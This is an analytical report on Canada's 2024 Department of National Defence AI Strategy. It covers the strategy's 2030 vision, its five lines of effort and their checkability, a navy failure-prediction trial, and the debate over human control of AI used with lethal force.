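# Canada's 2024 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy: vision, lines of effort, targets and delivery

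## Why the strategy was written and what it promises for 2030

The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Canada's first plan for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into its civilian defence ministry and its military. Official documents call the two bodies DND/CAF and all their personnel, in uniform or not, the Defence Team. The strategy commits both bodies to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030 and sorts the work into five lines of effort, a military planning term for groups of activities that serve one outcome.

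Bill Matthews and General Wayne Eyre signed the foreword. Matthews was then deputy minister, the department's senior civil servant, and Eyre was Chief of the Defence Staff, the country's top officer. Their signatures matter because the head of every top-level branch or command (a "Level 1 organization", or L1) reports to one or both of them. They announced the strategy's release to staff on 7 March 2024 in *DM/CDS Message* (Matthews and Eyre, 2024).

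The March release date is secure because Griffiths (2024), in *The CAF and AI*, described the strategy on a naval website on 12 March. Some coverage puts the release months later. An undated article by Morton, *The Department of National Defence produces its own artificial intelligence strategy*, says the department announced it "on Monday", but 7 March was a Thursday, and the article's photograph is from 19 June 2024. Gilmour (2024), in *The Use of AI by Canada's Armed Forces*, still called the strategy new on 5 August.

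The strategy was in development nearly two years before the public could read it. The Canadian Armed Forces mentioned an AI strategy "currently under development" in their modernization plan, the Digital Campaign Plan. *Fusing AI with National Defence* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm McMillan, dates the Digital Campaign Plan to 10 June 2022. In late 2023, Defence Minister Bill Blair was still describing the strategy as forthcoming.

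### The department's diagnosis of itself

The Department of National Defence (2024) admitted in the strategy that DND/CAF was "not yet positioned to adopt and take advantage of AI". Each command and service was pursuing AI on its own, and a few units had expertise while others had little skill or capacity. DND/CAF had no roadmap for coordinating investment, settling governance and building the ability to use AI safely. The department expected this to lead to missed chances to use AI well and to harm from biased data or unpredictable systems.

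It also blamed institutional habits. Spending and procedures had long centred on military hardware. Data owners declined to share their data, citing security. Leaders tended to keep authority at the top and reward conformity. Members with AI skills told the department that specializing had limited their careers, and some left the forces or moved to the reserves out of frustration.

The historian Robert Engen, who formerly taught at the Canadian Forces College, had already made a harsher version of this argument in *When the Teeth Eat the Tail*, a 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg. He argued that structure, history and culture, rather than technical shortcomings, hold back Canadian defence AI. He traces the problem to the 1960s, when the government merged the army, navy and air force into one service. Dozens of semi-autonomous L1s grew up inside it, each with its own computer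 systems, purchasing procedures and data requirements. In the 1990s the government cut the regular force from 89,000 to 60,000 and took 45 per cent of the personnel and resources from headquarters and support. Clerks, archivists and librarians were among the first to go, just as digital records were replacing paper. Engen adds a cultural cause, "operations primacy". The forces put the mission first, so money and promotion flow to fighting units (the "teeth") and away from the support functions (the "tail") on which AI depends. Ambitious officers also change jobs every two or three years, so they have little time to develop deep technical skill. He thought large-scale defence AI was "extremely unlikely" this decade without major structural and cultural change.

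The agreement between Engen and the department on fragmentation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Engen relied partly on an unapproved 2022 draft of the strategy. That draft warned that "many" defence uses of AI "will fall outside" federal guidance, whereas the published version says that "some" "may" do so.

The Department of National Defence's internal *Evaluation of Using Data as a Strategic Asset* (2023) provides firmer support. It examined 14 systems that L1s had built or were building to support decisions, and found the work fragmented, with "virtually no interactions" between L1s. Six of the 14 projects had what staff called an unofficial trigger, five began because a supervisor asked, and only three answered a request from a command. Only one L1 said it was formally documenting its new system. These were tools such as dashboards and report generators, not necessarily AI, but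 the same L1s would be building AI under the same arrangements.

The evaluators also found that branches built useful systems, often quickly, wherever they had a clear need, knew their data and could find the technical skills. Developers ran into faulty data in all 14 cases, and building the system gave them a chance to fix it. The evaluators therefore advised caution about spending on "abstract data literacy activities". This advice is in tension with the strategy, which treats data and digital literacy as a precondition for AI adoption. The 14 cases cannot settle the question because they exclude any projects that branches never started for lack of usable data. They do suggest that branches have built systems by working independently, even though that independence causes duplication.

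### The reasons for urgency

In the foreword, Matthews and Eyre worried most about falling behind allies. The Canadian Armed Forces' Digital Campaign Plan notes that Canada conducts most of its military operations in a coalition or in support of civil authorities at home. Coalition partners rely on a common operating picture, a shared and constantly updated view of where friendly and hostile forces are. Partners who use AI to assemble it can sense, decide and act faster than a force that compiles its share by hand, and Matthews and Eyre feared that Canada would lose its "credibility and relevance as a fighting force". Griffiths remarked that Canada may already have fallen behind, since the United States, Britain and Australia had all set up military AI centres before Canada announced its own.

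Another argument for the strategy is that modern sensors, according to the Department of National Defence, already produce more data than human analysts can process and interpret. On some navy ships, a single monitoring system logs the state of the machinery every half second. Salt (2025) points out in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* that the load will grow with the arrival of River-class destroyers, F-35 aircraft and new drones, and with a larger presence in the Arctic and the Indo-Pacific. This is the strongest of the arguments because it doesn't depend on what other countries do. But the department gives no figure for the backlog, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether AI has reduced it.

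The strategy discusses adversaries only briefly, noting that AI is becoming cheaper and easier to obtain and that China has announced that it means to dominate the field by 2030. The Digital Campaign Plan adds that states once decades behind have caught up or moved ahead, and that the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh showed what sensors, drones and long-range artillery can do together against static forces. That war is good evidence for digital targeting in general, but weaker evidence for AI in particular.

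The strategy also has a domestic reason. The forces are rebuilding their numbers and readiness, an effort they call reconstitution, and software that takes over repetitive work would free people for other jobs. Matthews and Eyre listed reconstitution first among the priorities in their launch message.

### The vision, clause by clause

The department stated its aims in one long sentence that begins "By 2030", which could mean the first day of that year or the last. If it means the first day, DND/CAF had five years and ten months from the release, and almost half of that had passed by December 2026. Eyre had already promised in the Digital Campaign Plan that the forces would be "digitally transformed by 2030". The AI strategy uses the same deadline and gives no separate estimate of how long AI adoption should take.

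Past experience makes the 2030 deadline look tight. Engen cites research by Lieutenant-Colonel Kenneth Bedley, who found that information technology projects under the department's standard approval process averaged 9.6 years between 2011 and 2015. A project of that length that began the day the strategy was released would finish in late 2033. Projects under 10 million Canadian dollars face much less scrutiny, so the deadline favours small purchases and existing products.

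By 2030, DND/CAF is to be an "AI-enabled organization" whose AI is "ethical, inclusive, and trusted". Trust matters for practical as well as moral reasons, because the department expects that its people will refuse to use tools in battle that they do not believe are safe.

The battle-space aim is "interoperability and advantage". Interoperability means that Canadian and allied systems work together, which a joint exercise can test. Canada could achieve it by adopting allied software and still have no advantage over anyone. Advantage also depends on what the opponent has, so Canada cannot measure it from its own data alone.

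For the corporate space, meaning administration, finance, personnel and supply, the aim is "improved stewardship", or better use of public resources. This wording, too, comes almost unchanged from the Digital Campaign Plan. The strategy gives no baseline for measuring the improvement.

The sentence ends by listing the means: a culture of innovation, a diverse workforce that is ready for AI, and secure partnerships. These are all inputs, so DND/CAF could train many people and sign many agreements without putting any AI system into service.

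### What would count as meeting the target

The year 2030 is the only dated target in the document, and the department never defines the "AI-enabled" state that DND/CAF is supposed to have reached by then. The foreword makes the term less clear. In it, Matthews and Eyre say that everyone already lives in an "AI-enabled world", and their examples are face recognition on phones, internet search and autocorrect. By that usage, an office full of smartphones is AI-enabled today. A stricter reader might require every command to plan its operations with AI, so in 2030 two readers could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the target had been met.

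Two years earlier, the Canadian Armed Forces had been more definite in their Digital Campaign Plan, which described stages of digital maturity. At the "Digitally Aware" stage, where they placed themselves in 2022, people handle data mostly by hand and analysis describes what has already happened. A "Digitally Enabled" force automates some of that work and uses its data to make predictions. A "Digitally Transformed" force automates most of it, and its systems recommend what to do. The plan attaches no numbers to the stages, but an assessor could visit a headquarters and judge roughly which one it had reached. "Enabled" is only the halfway point on that scale, and the AI strategy does not say whether it uses the word in the same sense.

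The department deliberately postponed the measures. It planned a maturity assessment, a survey of how far DND/CAF already uses AI and how well it can do so, as the baseline for later performance indicators, and it left timelines and milestones to follow-up documents. That order makes sense, because a threshold chosen without a baseline is a guess, and a definition of AI use written in 2024 would have become outdated quickly. But the people judged on these indicators will choose them after seeing the baseline, and until they do, the promise commits nobody to anything specific.

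A navy example in the strategy shows how the vague aim of "improved stewardship" could be made checkable. Defence scientists trained neural networks on three years of data from four ship systems, including the propulsion diesel engine. The networks could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time, with some false alarms, though the strategy does not give the number. A checkable target might be that, by 31 December 2029, the crew of every ship with this monitoring system will get at least three days' warning of 75 per cent of failures in those four systems, with no more than one false alarm per ship per month. These thresholds are invented, but an auditor could check the result against maintenance logs. The cap on false alarms is essential because without it, a system could meet the target by raising an alarm every day.

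### The policies underneath

When the strategy appeared, Canada's defence policy was *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, from 2017. That policy anticipated a larger role for data analytics, deep learning and autonomous systems, but in McMillan's reading it did not materially address AI. On 8 April 2024, 32 days after the AI strategy came out, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and Blair released an update, *Our North, Strong and Free*. The Department of National Defence's official overview, also titled *Our North, Strong and Free*, presents the update as building on the 2017 commitments, so the AI strategy still had a basis in defence policy. The update made the order of priorities more explicit. Blair, in the Department of National Defence's *MND Message* (2024), called protecting sovereignty in the Arctic and the north the most urgent task. The AI strategy is most closely linked to that task through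 the modernization of NORAD, the air defence command that Canada shares with the United States. Because the department promised to align AI spending with its priorities, the 2024 policy is the better standard for judging projects that began after it.

The AI strategy depends more directly on the Data Strategy of 2019. Machine learning finds patterns in past data and is unreliable when the data are poor, so the department told staff to carry out the two strategies together. The Data Strategy also set ambitious targets and left timelines and milestones to a later implementation plan, subject to budget (Department of National Defence, 2019). Two years later, *Implementing DND/CAF Data Strategy*, by the department's chief data officer, still described that plan and its 25 activities in the future tense (Walsh, 2021). A similar delay after March 2024 would leave less than four years before 2030.

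The AI strategy refers to the plan by name, so it did eventually exist. But four months before the strategy came out, evaluators at the Department of National Defence reported that DND/CAF had yet to codify its data, manage them properly, make them accessible or update them as often as users needed. They also found that the data work had no budget of its own, so L1s had paid for it out of their own funds and whatever the department could spare.

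## The five lines of effort and the work promised under each

For each of the five lines of effort, the Department of National Defence describes a problem, says what DND/CAF must do about it, and lists numbered activities. It sets no deadline for any of the 21 activities and names the office that will do the work for only a few of them.

Eight of the activities are easy to check because each should produce something definite, such as a centre, a review or a risk framework. Another seven would produce some visible result, but the department does not say how much would be enough. For the remaining six, the department promises only to explore, contribute, strengthen ties or the like, and almost any effort would meet those promises.

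| Line of effort | Activity | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fielding and employing AI capabilities | 1.1 Set up an AI Centre | Yes: the centre |
| | 1.2 Assess AI maturity and develop measures of progress | Yes: the assessment and indicators |
| | 1.3 Develop standards, checklists and processes for adopting AI | Yes: the documents |
| | 1.4 Develop governance for AI | Partly: the text promises only "options" |
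| 2. Change management | 2.1 Place decisions on AI at the lowest appropriate level | Partly: written delegations, though the strategy names no level |
| | 2.2 Identify and change incentives | Partly: new promotion or recognition rules, none specified |
| | 2.3 Fund AI as a defence capability enabler and cost it from the start | Yes: cost estimates in project plans |
| | 2.4 Identify, rank and address obstacles to adopting AI | Partly: a ranked list |
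| 3. Ethics, safety and trust | 3.1 Follow applicable laws, policies and guidelines | Partly: one project at a time |
| | 3.2 Develop ethics principles, a risk framework and operating practices | Yes: the framework |
| | 3.3 Integrate standards and develop requirements for trustworthy AI | Yes: the written requirements |
| | 3.4 Collaborate on ethical, safe and trusted AI | Partly: channels for discussing accidents with other states |
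| 4. Talent and training | 4.1 Review workforce needs | Yes: the review |
| | 4.2 Identify training priorities and develop or buy courses | Yes: the courses |
| | 4.3 Explore ways to recruit, retain and place AI talent | No: "explore" |
| 5. Partnerships | 5.1 Reinforce cooperation with allies | No: "reinforce" |
| | 5.2 Contribute to improving procurement | No: "contribute" |
| | 5.3 Contribute to secure data infrastructure and data sharing | No: "contribute" |
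| | 5.4 Enhance connections with academia | No: "enhance" |
| | 5.5 Develop and foster the defence innovation ecosystem | Partly: new funding lines |
| | 5.6 Work with government partners to protect defence interests | No: "work with" |

A "yes" in the table means the product would be visible, but it might not be useful. Engen quotes a 2022 external review by Louise Arbour, a former Supreme Court judge, who found that the military tends to answer hard problems with "a flurry of activities". She meant lists, inventories and new directives, produced whether or not they fix anything. Most of the eight checkable activities would produce documents of this kind.

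### Fielding and employing AI capabilities

The department admits under this line that it is "only beginning to identify" the AI capabilities it needs and that poor data hampers its efforts. It wants to use AI responsibly and openly to improve operations and administration. It also wants to integrate AI quickly, invest in the right priorities and be able to extend a tool that works in one unit to the whole organization.

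The Department of National Defence relies mainly on the AI Centre to carry out the strategy. The Centre is to keep a shared repository of applications, techniques and data, build tools for problems that several branches share, and help commands develop their own. It is also to lead the writing of standards and checklists. Some will help staff decide whether a problem suits AI, since the department wants to use AI only where it can reasonably expect better results than existing methods give. Others will help project teams buy AI and assess its risks to privacy, safety and human rights. Because the Centre also has to write the ethics framework and the procedures that local units will follow, a delay at the Centre would hold up work under three of the five lines.

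This line does not commit DND/CAF to fielding any particular AI system, despite its name. Its four activities produce a centre, an assessment, a set of tools and governance options. DND/CAF could complete all 21 activities in the strategy without putting any AI system into service. The strategy refers readers to an Annex A for a list of possible uses, but its table of contents lists no annex. The Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 1*, the web version of the chapter, omits the reference.

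The promise on governance is also weaker than its heading, "Develop governance for AI". The department says only that it will develop and consider options, which it could do without deciding on any of them.

The department's preconditions for the rest of the work are well-governed data with the right security classification, cloud infrastructure, and a protected space for developing applications. As an example of what happens without them, Salt says security classification can prevent staff from using sensitive data in more open systems such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The tool is then unavailable for some of the work where it might help most. He names Secret Cloud among the other capabilities the forces still need to integrate.

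Yet none of the 21 activities is to build that cloud or clean up the data, which together are the strategy's most important dependency. The department promises to fund such foundations under change management, but it leaves the data work to the separate Data Strategy, which had already moved slowly.

The maturity assessment is also time-sensitive, because the performance indicators depend on its baseline. If it were late, nobody could reconstruct with confidence how much AI the commands were using in March 2024. The baseline would then include any progress made before the survey, and the indicators would not count it.

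### Change management

This line of effort addresses habits that the department blamed for its slow start, such as guarding data and rewarding conformity. The intended outcome is that DND/CAF will treat digital transformation as the foundation for AI, work across branches, accept disruption and adapt continuously. This outcome describes attitudes and behaviour but sets no point at which the change would be complete.

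The most unusual promise is a "no-blame approach" to early failure. A team often cannot know whether its data will support a useful model until it tries to build one. The department therefore wants protected environments where a model can fail without harming an operation. It also wants to change promotions, recognition and career structures so that people have more reason to innovate and risk less by doing so. This matters because officers change postings so often that a year spent on a model that does not work could take up half of one. As Engen describes it, they also earn promotion through quick, visible results.

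One low-risk trial described in the strategy is a prototype chatbot, built by data scientists in the department's Digital Transformation Office, that answers questions about military dress rules and links to the relevant passage. Its developers put its accuracy at over 90 per cent, though the department does not say how they measured it. They had run it only in test environments, where wrong answers would harm nobody and users could report them.

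Removing blame does not by itself produce learning. Salt reports that industry professionals at a defence AI conference in Ottawa saw experimentation as inevitable and cared more about the later steps that let an organization build on what it has learned. The planned repository covers applications, techniques and data, but the department does not mention a record of failed trials. Without one, one command could repeat another's mistake. The blame-free approach also needs a limit, because the strategy elsewhere demands clear accountability for AI systems. The department ties the approach to "early failure" in protected settings but does not say when a trial stops being early.

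The commitment on costing is more concrete. The Department of National Defence warns of the "hidden costs of AI", including data and computation, and wants every program and project to include them from the start. An auditor with access to project files could check whether the estimates are there. For the navy's failure-prediction system, a full estimate might cover storing the sensor readings, matching them to repair logs, running the model and retraining it after a refit. The aim is to prevent a common failure, in which a successful trial ends because nobody budgeted for running the system. New projects must also consider whether AI could help, and DND/CAF must assess whether existing equipment needs AI added to it.

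A project priced at C$9 million could cross the C$10 million threshold for closer scrutiny once its planners added the costs of data and computing, so some planners would have a reason to leave those costs out. The strategy gives no dollar figure for any of this.

### Local authority and common processes

The department also wants decisions on AI made "at the lowest appropriate level", because it believes local teams develop solutions to specific needs. A maintenance squadron could test a model on its own fault records without asking the head of its command. But the department does not specify what rank, spending limit or degree of risk would make a level appropriate. Engen found the same phrase in the 2022 draft and expected it to mean the L1s, because they tend to concentrate authority at the top of their own organizations. If he is right, authority would stay roughly where it was.

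The Department of National Defence complains that commands pursue AI separately, but it also proposes to give people inside them more freedom. It tries to reconcile the two in a single sentence of its *Line of Effort 2*, under which leaders are to have authority to experiment "while selecting and respecting the AI adoption processes" that the AI Centre has developed. This means the Centre writes several procedures, and a local leader chooses the one that best suits the circumstances and then has to follow it. An office chatbot might need only a short checklist, while a tool for operations might need full testing.

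This is a workable compromise if the Centre writes its procedures promptly and leaders choose among them in good faith. The department does not say who would overrule a leader who picked the easiest procedure, or what a unit should do when none fits. Under the strategy, the Centre supports, advises, guides and coordinates, but it has no stated power to stop a project.

Experience inside DND/CAF partly supports each side. The department's evaluators found that branches working alone had built useful data systems. Engen says the special operations command can avoid bureaucracy better than other L1s because it has autonomy, its own authorities and direct access to decision-makers. It has used that position to start its own digital and data analytics program, Gradient Ascent, but too little is public to tell how well the program works.

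Personnel retention is a less encouraging precedent. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of Canadian Armed Forces Retention* found that unit commanders were taking the initiative to keep their people, but that the L1s' efforts were poorly coordinated with the central retention strategy, partly because few people knew about it. Coordination suffered further because the office responsible for managing the L1s' tasks under the strategy had lost its funding. Work on AI could be just as poorly coordinated with the AI Centre's procedures if commanders do not know them or the Centre lacks money.

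Commands also have their own plans and priorities. Simpson, Paquette and colleagues note in *Militarizing AI* that the army, the air force and the special operations command have each published guidance that covers AI. Engen reports that the army chose to modernize its tactical command and surveillance systems first and put off wider investment in data analytics and AI until at least 2025 to 2030. Without central direction, commands seem likely to buy what helps the next operation and leave shared foundations to others, which is a good argument for a stronger centre, at least for data and infrastructure.

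The Department of National Defence has since moved in that direction, at least in its language. Its *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026) describes the AI Centre as "evolving to enable and govern" adoption. It also describes an AI Project Inventory meant to encourage reuse and reduce duplication. With an inventory, the Centre could see that two commands were building the same thing, but it would still need authority to make one of them stop.

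### Ethics, safety and trust

This line of effort concerns the department's legitimacy. The department's authority to use force rests on public consent, which AI could damage by discriminating, producing decisions nobody can explain, or leaking classified information. The department aims to have operating practices and risk frameworks that keep AI ethical, inclusive, legal, safe and trusted.

The department observes that many organizations have written AI ethics principles but that most have failed to explain how to apply them. It proposes a framework that covers a system from design to retirement. A project team would identify who might be harmed, including in their rights, health or economic interests, and find ways to reduce that harm. The greater the risk, the more transparency and human involvement the system would need. Where AI supports a human judgement, the team would have to give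 a written justification for using it and make the final decision traceable. Teams would also apply GBA Plus (Gender-Based Analysis Plus), the government's method for checking how a policy affects different groups of people.

Salt's practical reason for writing such rules centrally is that clear guidelines would spare operational commanders from working out for themselves whether a particular use of AI meets accepted standards. That benefit depends on rules specific enough to settle real cases. The department also intends to keep revising the framework, so anyone judging it will need to know which version applied when a project began.

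The promise to obey existing laws and policies adds no new duty, but it involves outside reviewers. The Department of National Defence says it will respond to guidance from the Privacy Commissioner and two national security review bodies, one of them made up of parliamentarians. Their reports could reveal breaches that DND/CAF would not publicize. The plan to collaborate with others includes a more ambitious proposal, which Canada cannot deliver alone, for channels through which states could tell each other about accidents and unexpected behaviour by AI systems.

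### Talent and training

DND/CAF has few people with AI skills and, by its own account, "often struggles to make use of" those it has. Some members called their specialization "career limiting", saying they had to choose between staying in their technical field and following a path that led to promotion.

Engen traces this choice to the promotion system, in which an officer who stays in one job long enough to become an expert gives up advancement. At the middle ranks, promotion depends heavily on commanding operations successfully, and people in other careers are unofficially shut out of the most senior posts. A data scientist in uniform can therefore do excellent work for years and still fall behind a colleague who moved every two years. Recent evidence suggests constant moves drive out other members too. In its retention evaluation, the Government of Canada lists geographic relocation and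 dissatisfaction with the institution as key causes of mid-career departures.

The department wants a diverse workforce with the skills to build and use AI. It plans first to review which skills DND/CAF needs, including those of lawyers, buyers and personnel staff who support AI projects, and then to develop or buy courses. It notes that good training is often free or cheap, and that the harder part is letting people take it during working hours and use the skills afterwards. Leaders would learn to judge how much human involvement a system's decisions need. People whose repetitive tasks disappear would retrain for work that needs judgement.

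For specialists, the department suggests technical reserves, more flexible careers and entry above the lowest level. A machine learning engineer could keep a civilian job and serve part-time, and the forces could recognize their skill "outside traditional ranks". This would give DND/CAF access to people whose full-time salaries it cannot match. It might also retain, part-time, frustrated specialists who would otherwise leave altogether. But a rewarding reserve could give specialists another reason to leave the regular force, where the career problem would remain.

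The US Department of the Air Force plans a dual-track career model in which AI experts can advance as technical experts instead of moving into management, according to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026). That would remove the choice that Canadian members described. The Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 4* says that career pathways "will need to be reviewed and adapted", but in the numbered activity the department commits only to "explore and identify" ways to recruit and retain talent.

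The published passage on frustrated members is also milder than the 2022 draft. It omits the sentence that came next in the draft, as Engen quotes it: "This must change if DND/CAF is to rise to the AI challenge." Engen doubted that DND/CAF could build a reliable supply of AI talent from within, since an overhaul of promotions would meet fierce resistance, and thought it might have to rely on contractors and outside partners for its major AI needs.

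### Partnerships

The last and longest list covers those partners. The most advanced AI now comes from companies, universities and open-source developers, so the department wants secure partnerships and a lively defence AI sector that can supply technology compatible with that of Canada's allies. It plans to work with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It also wants common datasets, staff exchanges with universities and more support for Canadian firms.

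Much of this builds on existing programs. The largest is Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS), which Engen describes as an investment of 85 million Canadian dollars a year for 20 years. Roughly two-thirds of the proposals it receives involve AI. A competitive project starts with up to six months of funding and can win another twelve months at a higher rate, after which it needs funding from elsewhere. The strategy acknowledges this gap and calls for long-term investment "beyond experimentation to scale", but gives no amount.

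Ties with universities can also lapse. Engen describes a research network at Concordia University in Montreal, funded by the department in 2019–20, that wrote many briefing notes on accountability, privacy and the ethics of military AI. Its last notes date from November 2021, and the department had not renewed the grant when he wrote in 2023. The promise to "enhance connections with academia" is too vague to show whether such a loss matters or whether a new agreement elsewhere would make up for it.

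Procurement is the hardest problem in this line of effort. Engen explains that three government departments have to agree on a purchase. The standard process also runs in strict sequence, and each phase takes one to four years. That suits ships better than software that changes every few months. The fast track for urgent needs is open only to projects that directly affect combat operations and help save lives. A tactical tool that uses AI might qualify, but a shared data platform almost certainly would not. Salt adds that a contract designed for AI in 2025 will not suit the capabilities of 2035.

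Engen quotes the 2022 draft on the need to "improve the procurement process". The published strategy promises to "contribute to improving" it. The new wording is more accurate, because the department cannot change the process alone, but the department could keep the promise just by attending meetings with the federal purchasing department.

The Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 5* warns that potential adversaries constantly target Canada's allies, companies and universities, and says that the department must establish guidelines for keeping its partnerships secure. None of the six numbered activities requires the department to write these guidelines, although that promise would have been easy to check. The closest is the last, which asks only for "attention to the security of the supply chain" and to the need for export controls on sensitive Canadian technology.

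## Which uses of AI come first, and how much human control they need

The strategy comes closest to listing priorities in one paragraph under the first line of effort, where the Department of National Defence accepts that it cannot field everything at once.

The strategy gives priority to AI systems that support commitments in the Departmental Plan, the yearly plan each federal department gives Parliament for using its money. These systems should help people make decisions, improve processes, or take over repetitive or dangerous tasks. The first efforts are to support military operations and the administrative work that helps the forces rebuild their numbers and readiness.

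This order of priority rules out very little. Operations and administration come first equally, so software that sorts recruits' applications and software that analyses drone footage would both qualify. The Departmental Plan also changes every year, so a project that fits one year's priorities may not fit the next year's. The department's short list of programs that it expects will use AI is a better guide to what "operations first" means. The programs are NORAD modernization, a national operations and intelligence centre, and joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, all of which collect and interpret information.

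### The missing Annex A

The Department of National Defence intended the missing annex to hold "a more complete list of the potential focus areas". The English PDF ends with its conclusion on page 27, and the library catalogue entry also gives 27 pages, so the gap is not a fault in one copy. The web edition, dated 11 March 2024, lists no annex in its contents and drops the reference to it, so someone seems to have noticed the problem and removed the reference instead of publishing the list.

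The closest substitute for the annex is a page of examples grouped by technique. They include predicting troop and fleet movements, planning paths for bomb disposal robots, digitizing documents and analysing how people walk in order to prevent injuries. The page illustrates what AI can do, but the department does not rank the examples or give them owners or dates. Without the annex, an outsider cannot tell whether a system fielded in 2026 was a priority in 2024.

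### When AI is the right tool

The Department of National Defence's *Guiding Principles* describes AI as "a means to solve a problem, not an end in itself". Staff should therefore choose it only if they have defined the problem properly, have the necessary data, technology and people, and can reasonably expect better results than existing methods give. They should also understand the risks. The comparison with existing methods is the most demanding condition because it requires measuring how well those methods work.

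The navy's failure-prediction trial shows how easily that measurement can be left out. In 2018 the Royal Canadian Navy asked defence scientists whether data from its ships' monitoring systems could predict failures on board. The problem was clear. A breakdown at sea can endanger the crew, and enough warning would let them replace the equipment before it fails.

The scientists used sensor readings from the diesel generator, gear box and propeller shaft as well as the propulsion engine. They combined the readings, taken every half second, into five-minute blocks of about 600 readings per sensor, and labelled the data as normal or preceding a failure. They used repair logs and deficiency reports to help confirm the failures.

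They then trained autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. An autoencoder that has learned an engine's normal patterns reconstructs them well but makes larger errors on unusual ones, and a large error can trigger an alarm. The method suits machinery that rarely fails, because normal operation provides plenty of training examples.

The trial meets the conditions on the problem and the data, but its result is harder to judge. The 75 per cent success rate probably means that the networks caught three failures in four. It could also mean that three alarms in four were correct, which would be a very different result. The warning time of "up to a week" is a maximum, so it is unclear how much notice a crew would usually get.

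The missing false-alarm rate matters too, as an invented example shows. Suppose the navy monitors its machines for 1,000 machine-weeks (a machine-week is one machine running for one week), and 20 of those weeks end in a failure. The system catches 15 of the 20, or 75 per cent. If it also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 980 weeks, the crew gets 49 false alarms, and only 15 of its 64 alarms are real. The table shows the same example at other rates.

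| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms out of all alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| 5% | 49 | 15 of 64 | 23% |
| 10% | 98 | 15 of 113 | 13% |

A sailor who has answered three alarms and found healthy engines may be slower to answer the fourth. Even so, the system could be worth having at the 5 per cent rate. The savings would cover its 49 wasted inspections if each failure it caught saved more than about 3.3 times the cost of one wasted inspection, and an engine failure far from port could easily cost more than that. A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off, because the system would be right in 946 of the 1,000 weeks, while one that never raised an alarm would be right in 980.

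The department also doesn't say how many of these failures crews would have caught through ordinary inspections. If they would have caught 14 of the 20, replacing those inspections with the networks would catch one more failure but produce 49 false alarms. The department claims only that the results were "promising enough to warrant further testing", which is fair, but the results do not show that the system passes the department's own test.

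The department also gives the dress-policy chatbot's accuracy without reporting how often people find the right rule by searching the document or asking a colleague. The omission matters less here because a mistake does little harm and the chatbot points users to the passage it relied on, so they can check the answer.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

The Department of National Defence wants AI to "augment, not replace" human action and decisions, with human involvement matched to each system's risk and impact. That involvement "may be minimal" for low-risk uses, but uses involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". The department left the cases in between to a risk framework that it planned under the strategy's ethics line of effort.

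The department thinks chatbots of this kind could answer questions about other policies too, but the risk depends on the use as much as on the software. An error about where to pin a medal might embarrass the wearer, but the same software could get someone killed if it gave a wrong answer about when to open fire.

The strategy is firmer on lethal force than the 2017 defence policy, which promised only "appropriate human involvement", but the department does not define "in the loop". The phrase usually means that a system cannot act until a person approves, whereas a system with a person "on the loop" acts unless that person stops it. Even under that definition of "in the loop", the rule does not specify how much time the person must have to decide or what they must know. It is also unclear whether "applications involving lethal force" covers only weapons or also software that draws up target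 lists.

At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, Defence Minister Bill Blair promised that "humans will always remain at the forefront of significant decisions", according to Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military*. This covers more than lethal decisions, but it does not settle how much control humans must have, because a person can be at the forefront of a decision without having to approve it. Canada was among 61 countries that endorsed the summit's blueprint, under which responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". The United States, Britain, Germany and France also endorsed it, but China, Russia and Israel were not on the list.

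Two months later, on 7 November 2024, Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, testified before the House of Commons defence committee (Standing Committee on National Defence, *Evidence*, 2024). In her statement, available on openparliament.ca, she said that Canada's position on working with allies that may deploy autonomous weapons "requires more precise articulation", especially on human oversight. She was discussing that year's defence policy update, but her criticism applies equally to the AI strategy.

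Marijan criticized the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which the United States prefers in international talks, in an interview with Puddister (2025), *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for ‘meaningful human control’ over AI-enabled warfare*. She thought it allowed a state to decide that little or no involvement was needed. The Canadian strategy uses the same phrase, though its rule on lethal force removes some of that discretion.

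She prefers a fuller standard, which draws on work by the researchers Richard Moyes and Heather Roff. It calls for predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, a chance for people to intervene in time, and accountability. The Canadian strategy touches on most of these, but it doesn't require that people have time to intervene.

Time may be the most important of them. In Policy Options (2025), Nishtha Gupta, a public policy student at the University of British Columbia, cites reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each strike in Gaza suggested by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew that it misidentified about one target in ten. Each of those strikes had a human in the loop, but at that pace one officer could approve 100 targets in 33 minutes, and about ten of them would be mistakes.

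Gupta wants a public directive that would guarantee people enough time and information to stop a lethal action. It would also require suppliers to give independent reviewers event logs and records of model versions when something went wrong. An inspector could check whether a system met those conditions, but the strategy's wording doesn't allow such a check.

### Whether the rule can hold

By 2026 the Canadian debate had shifted to whether the rule could survive. In March, *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026) described how the US government had turned on Anthropic, an American AI developer, for refusing to let its models power autonomous weapons. This matters to Canada because its forces usually fight in coalitions, often beside American forces. Daniel Araya of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, told Reevely that automated warfare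 was "inevitable" because AI is too fast for humans to mediate.

Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer, is less troubled by some kinds of automation. Automated systems already defend ships against incoming fire, and she questions whether a human in the loop makes a difference where there are only military targets. She worries about attacks in populated areas, which she thinks current systems cannot handle. She puts more weight on responsibility, saying that officers who give an AI system freedom to strike answer for the result, even if they do not understand how the system works.

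Her examples suggest that the Canadian rule is too strict in some cases and too loose in others. Read literally, it could stop a ship's automatic gun from firing at an attacking aircraft with a pilot on board until someone approved the shot. It would also let an officer approve a new target every 20 seconds.

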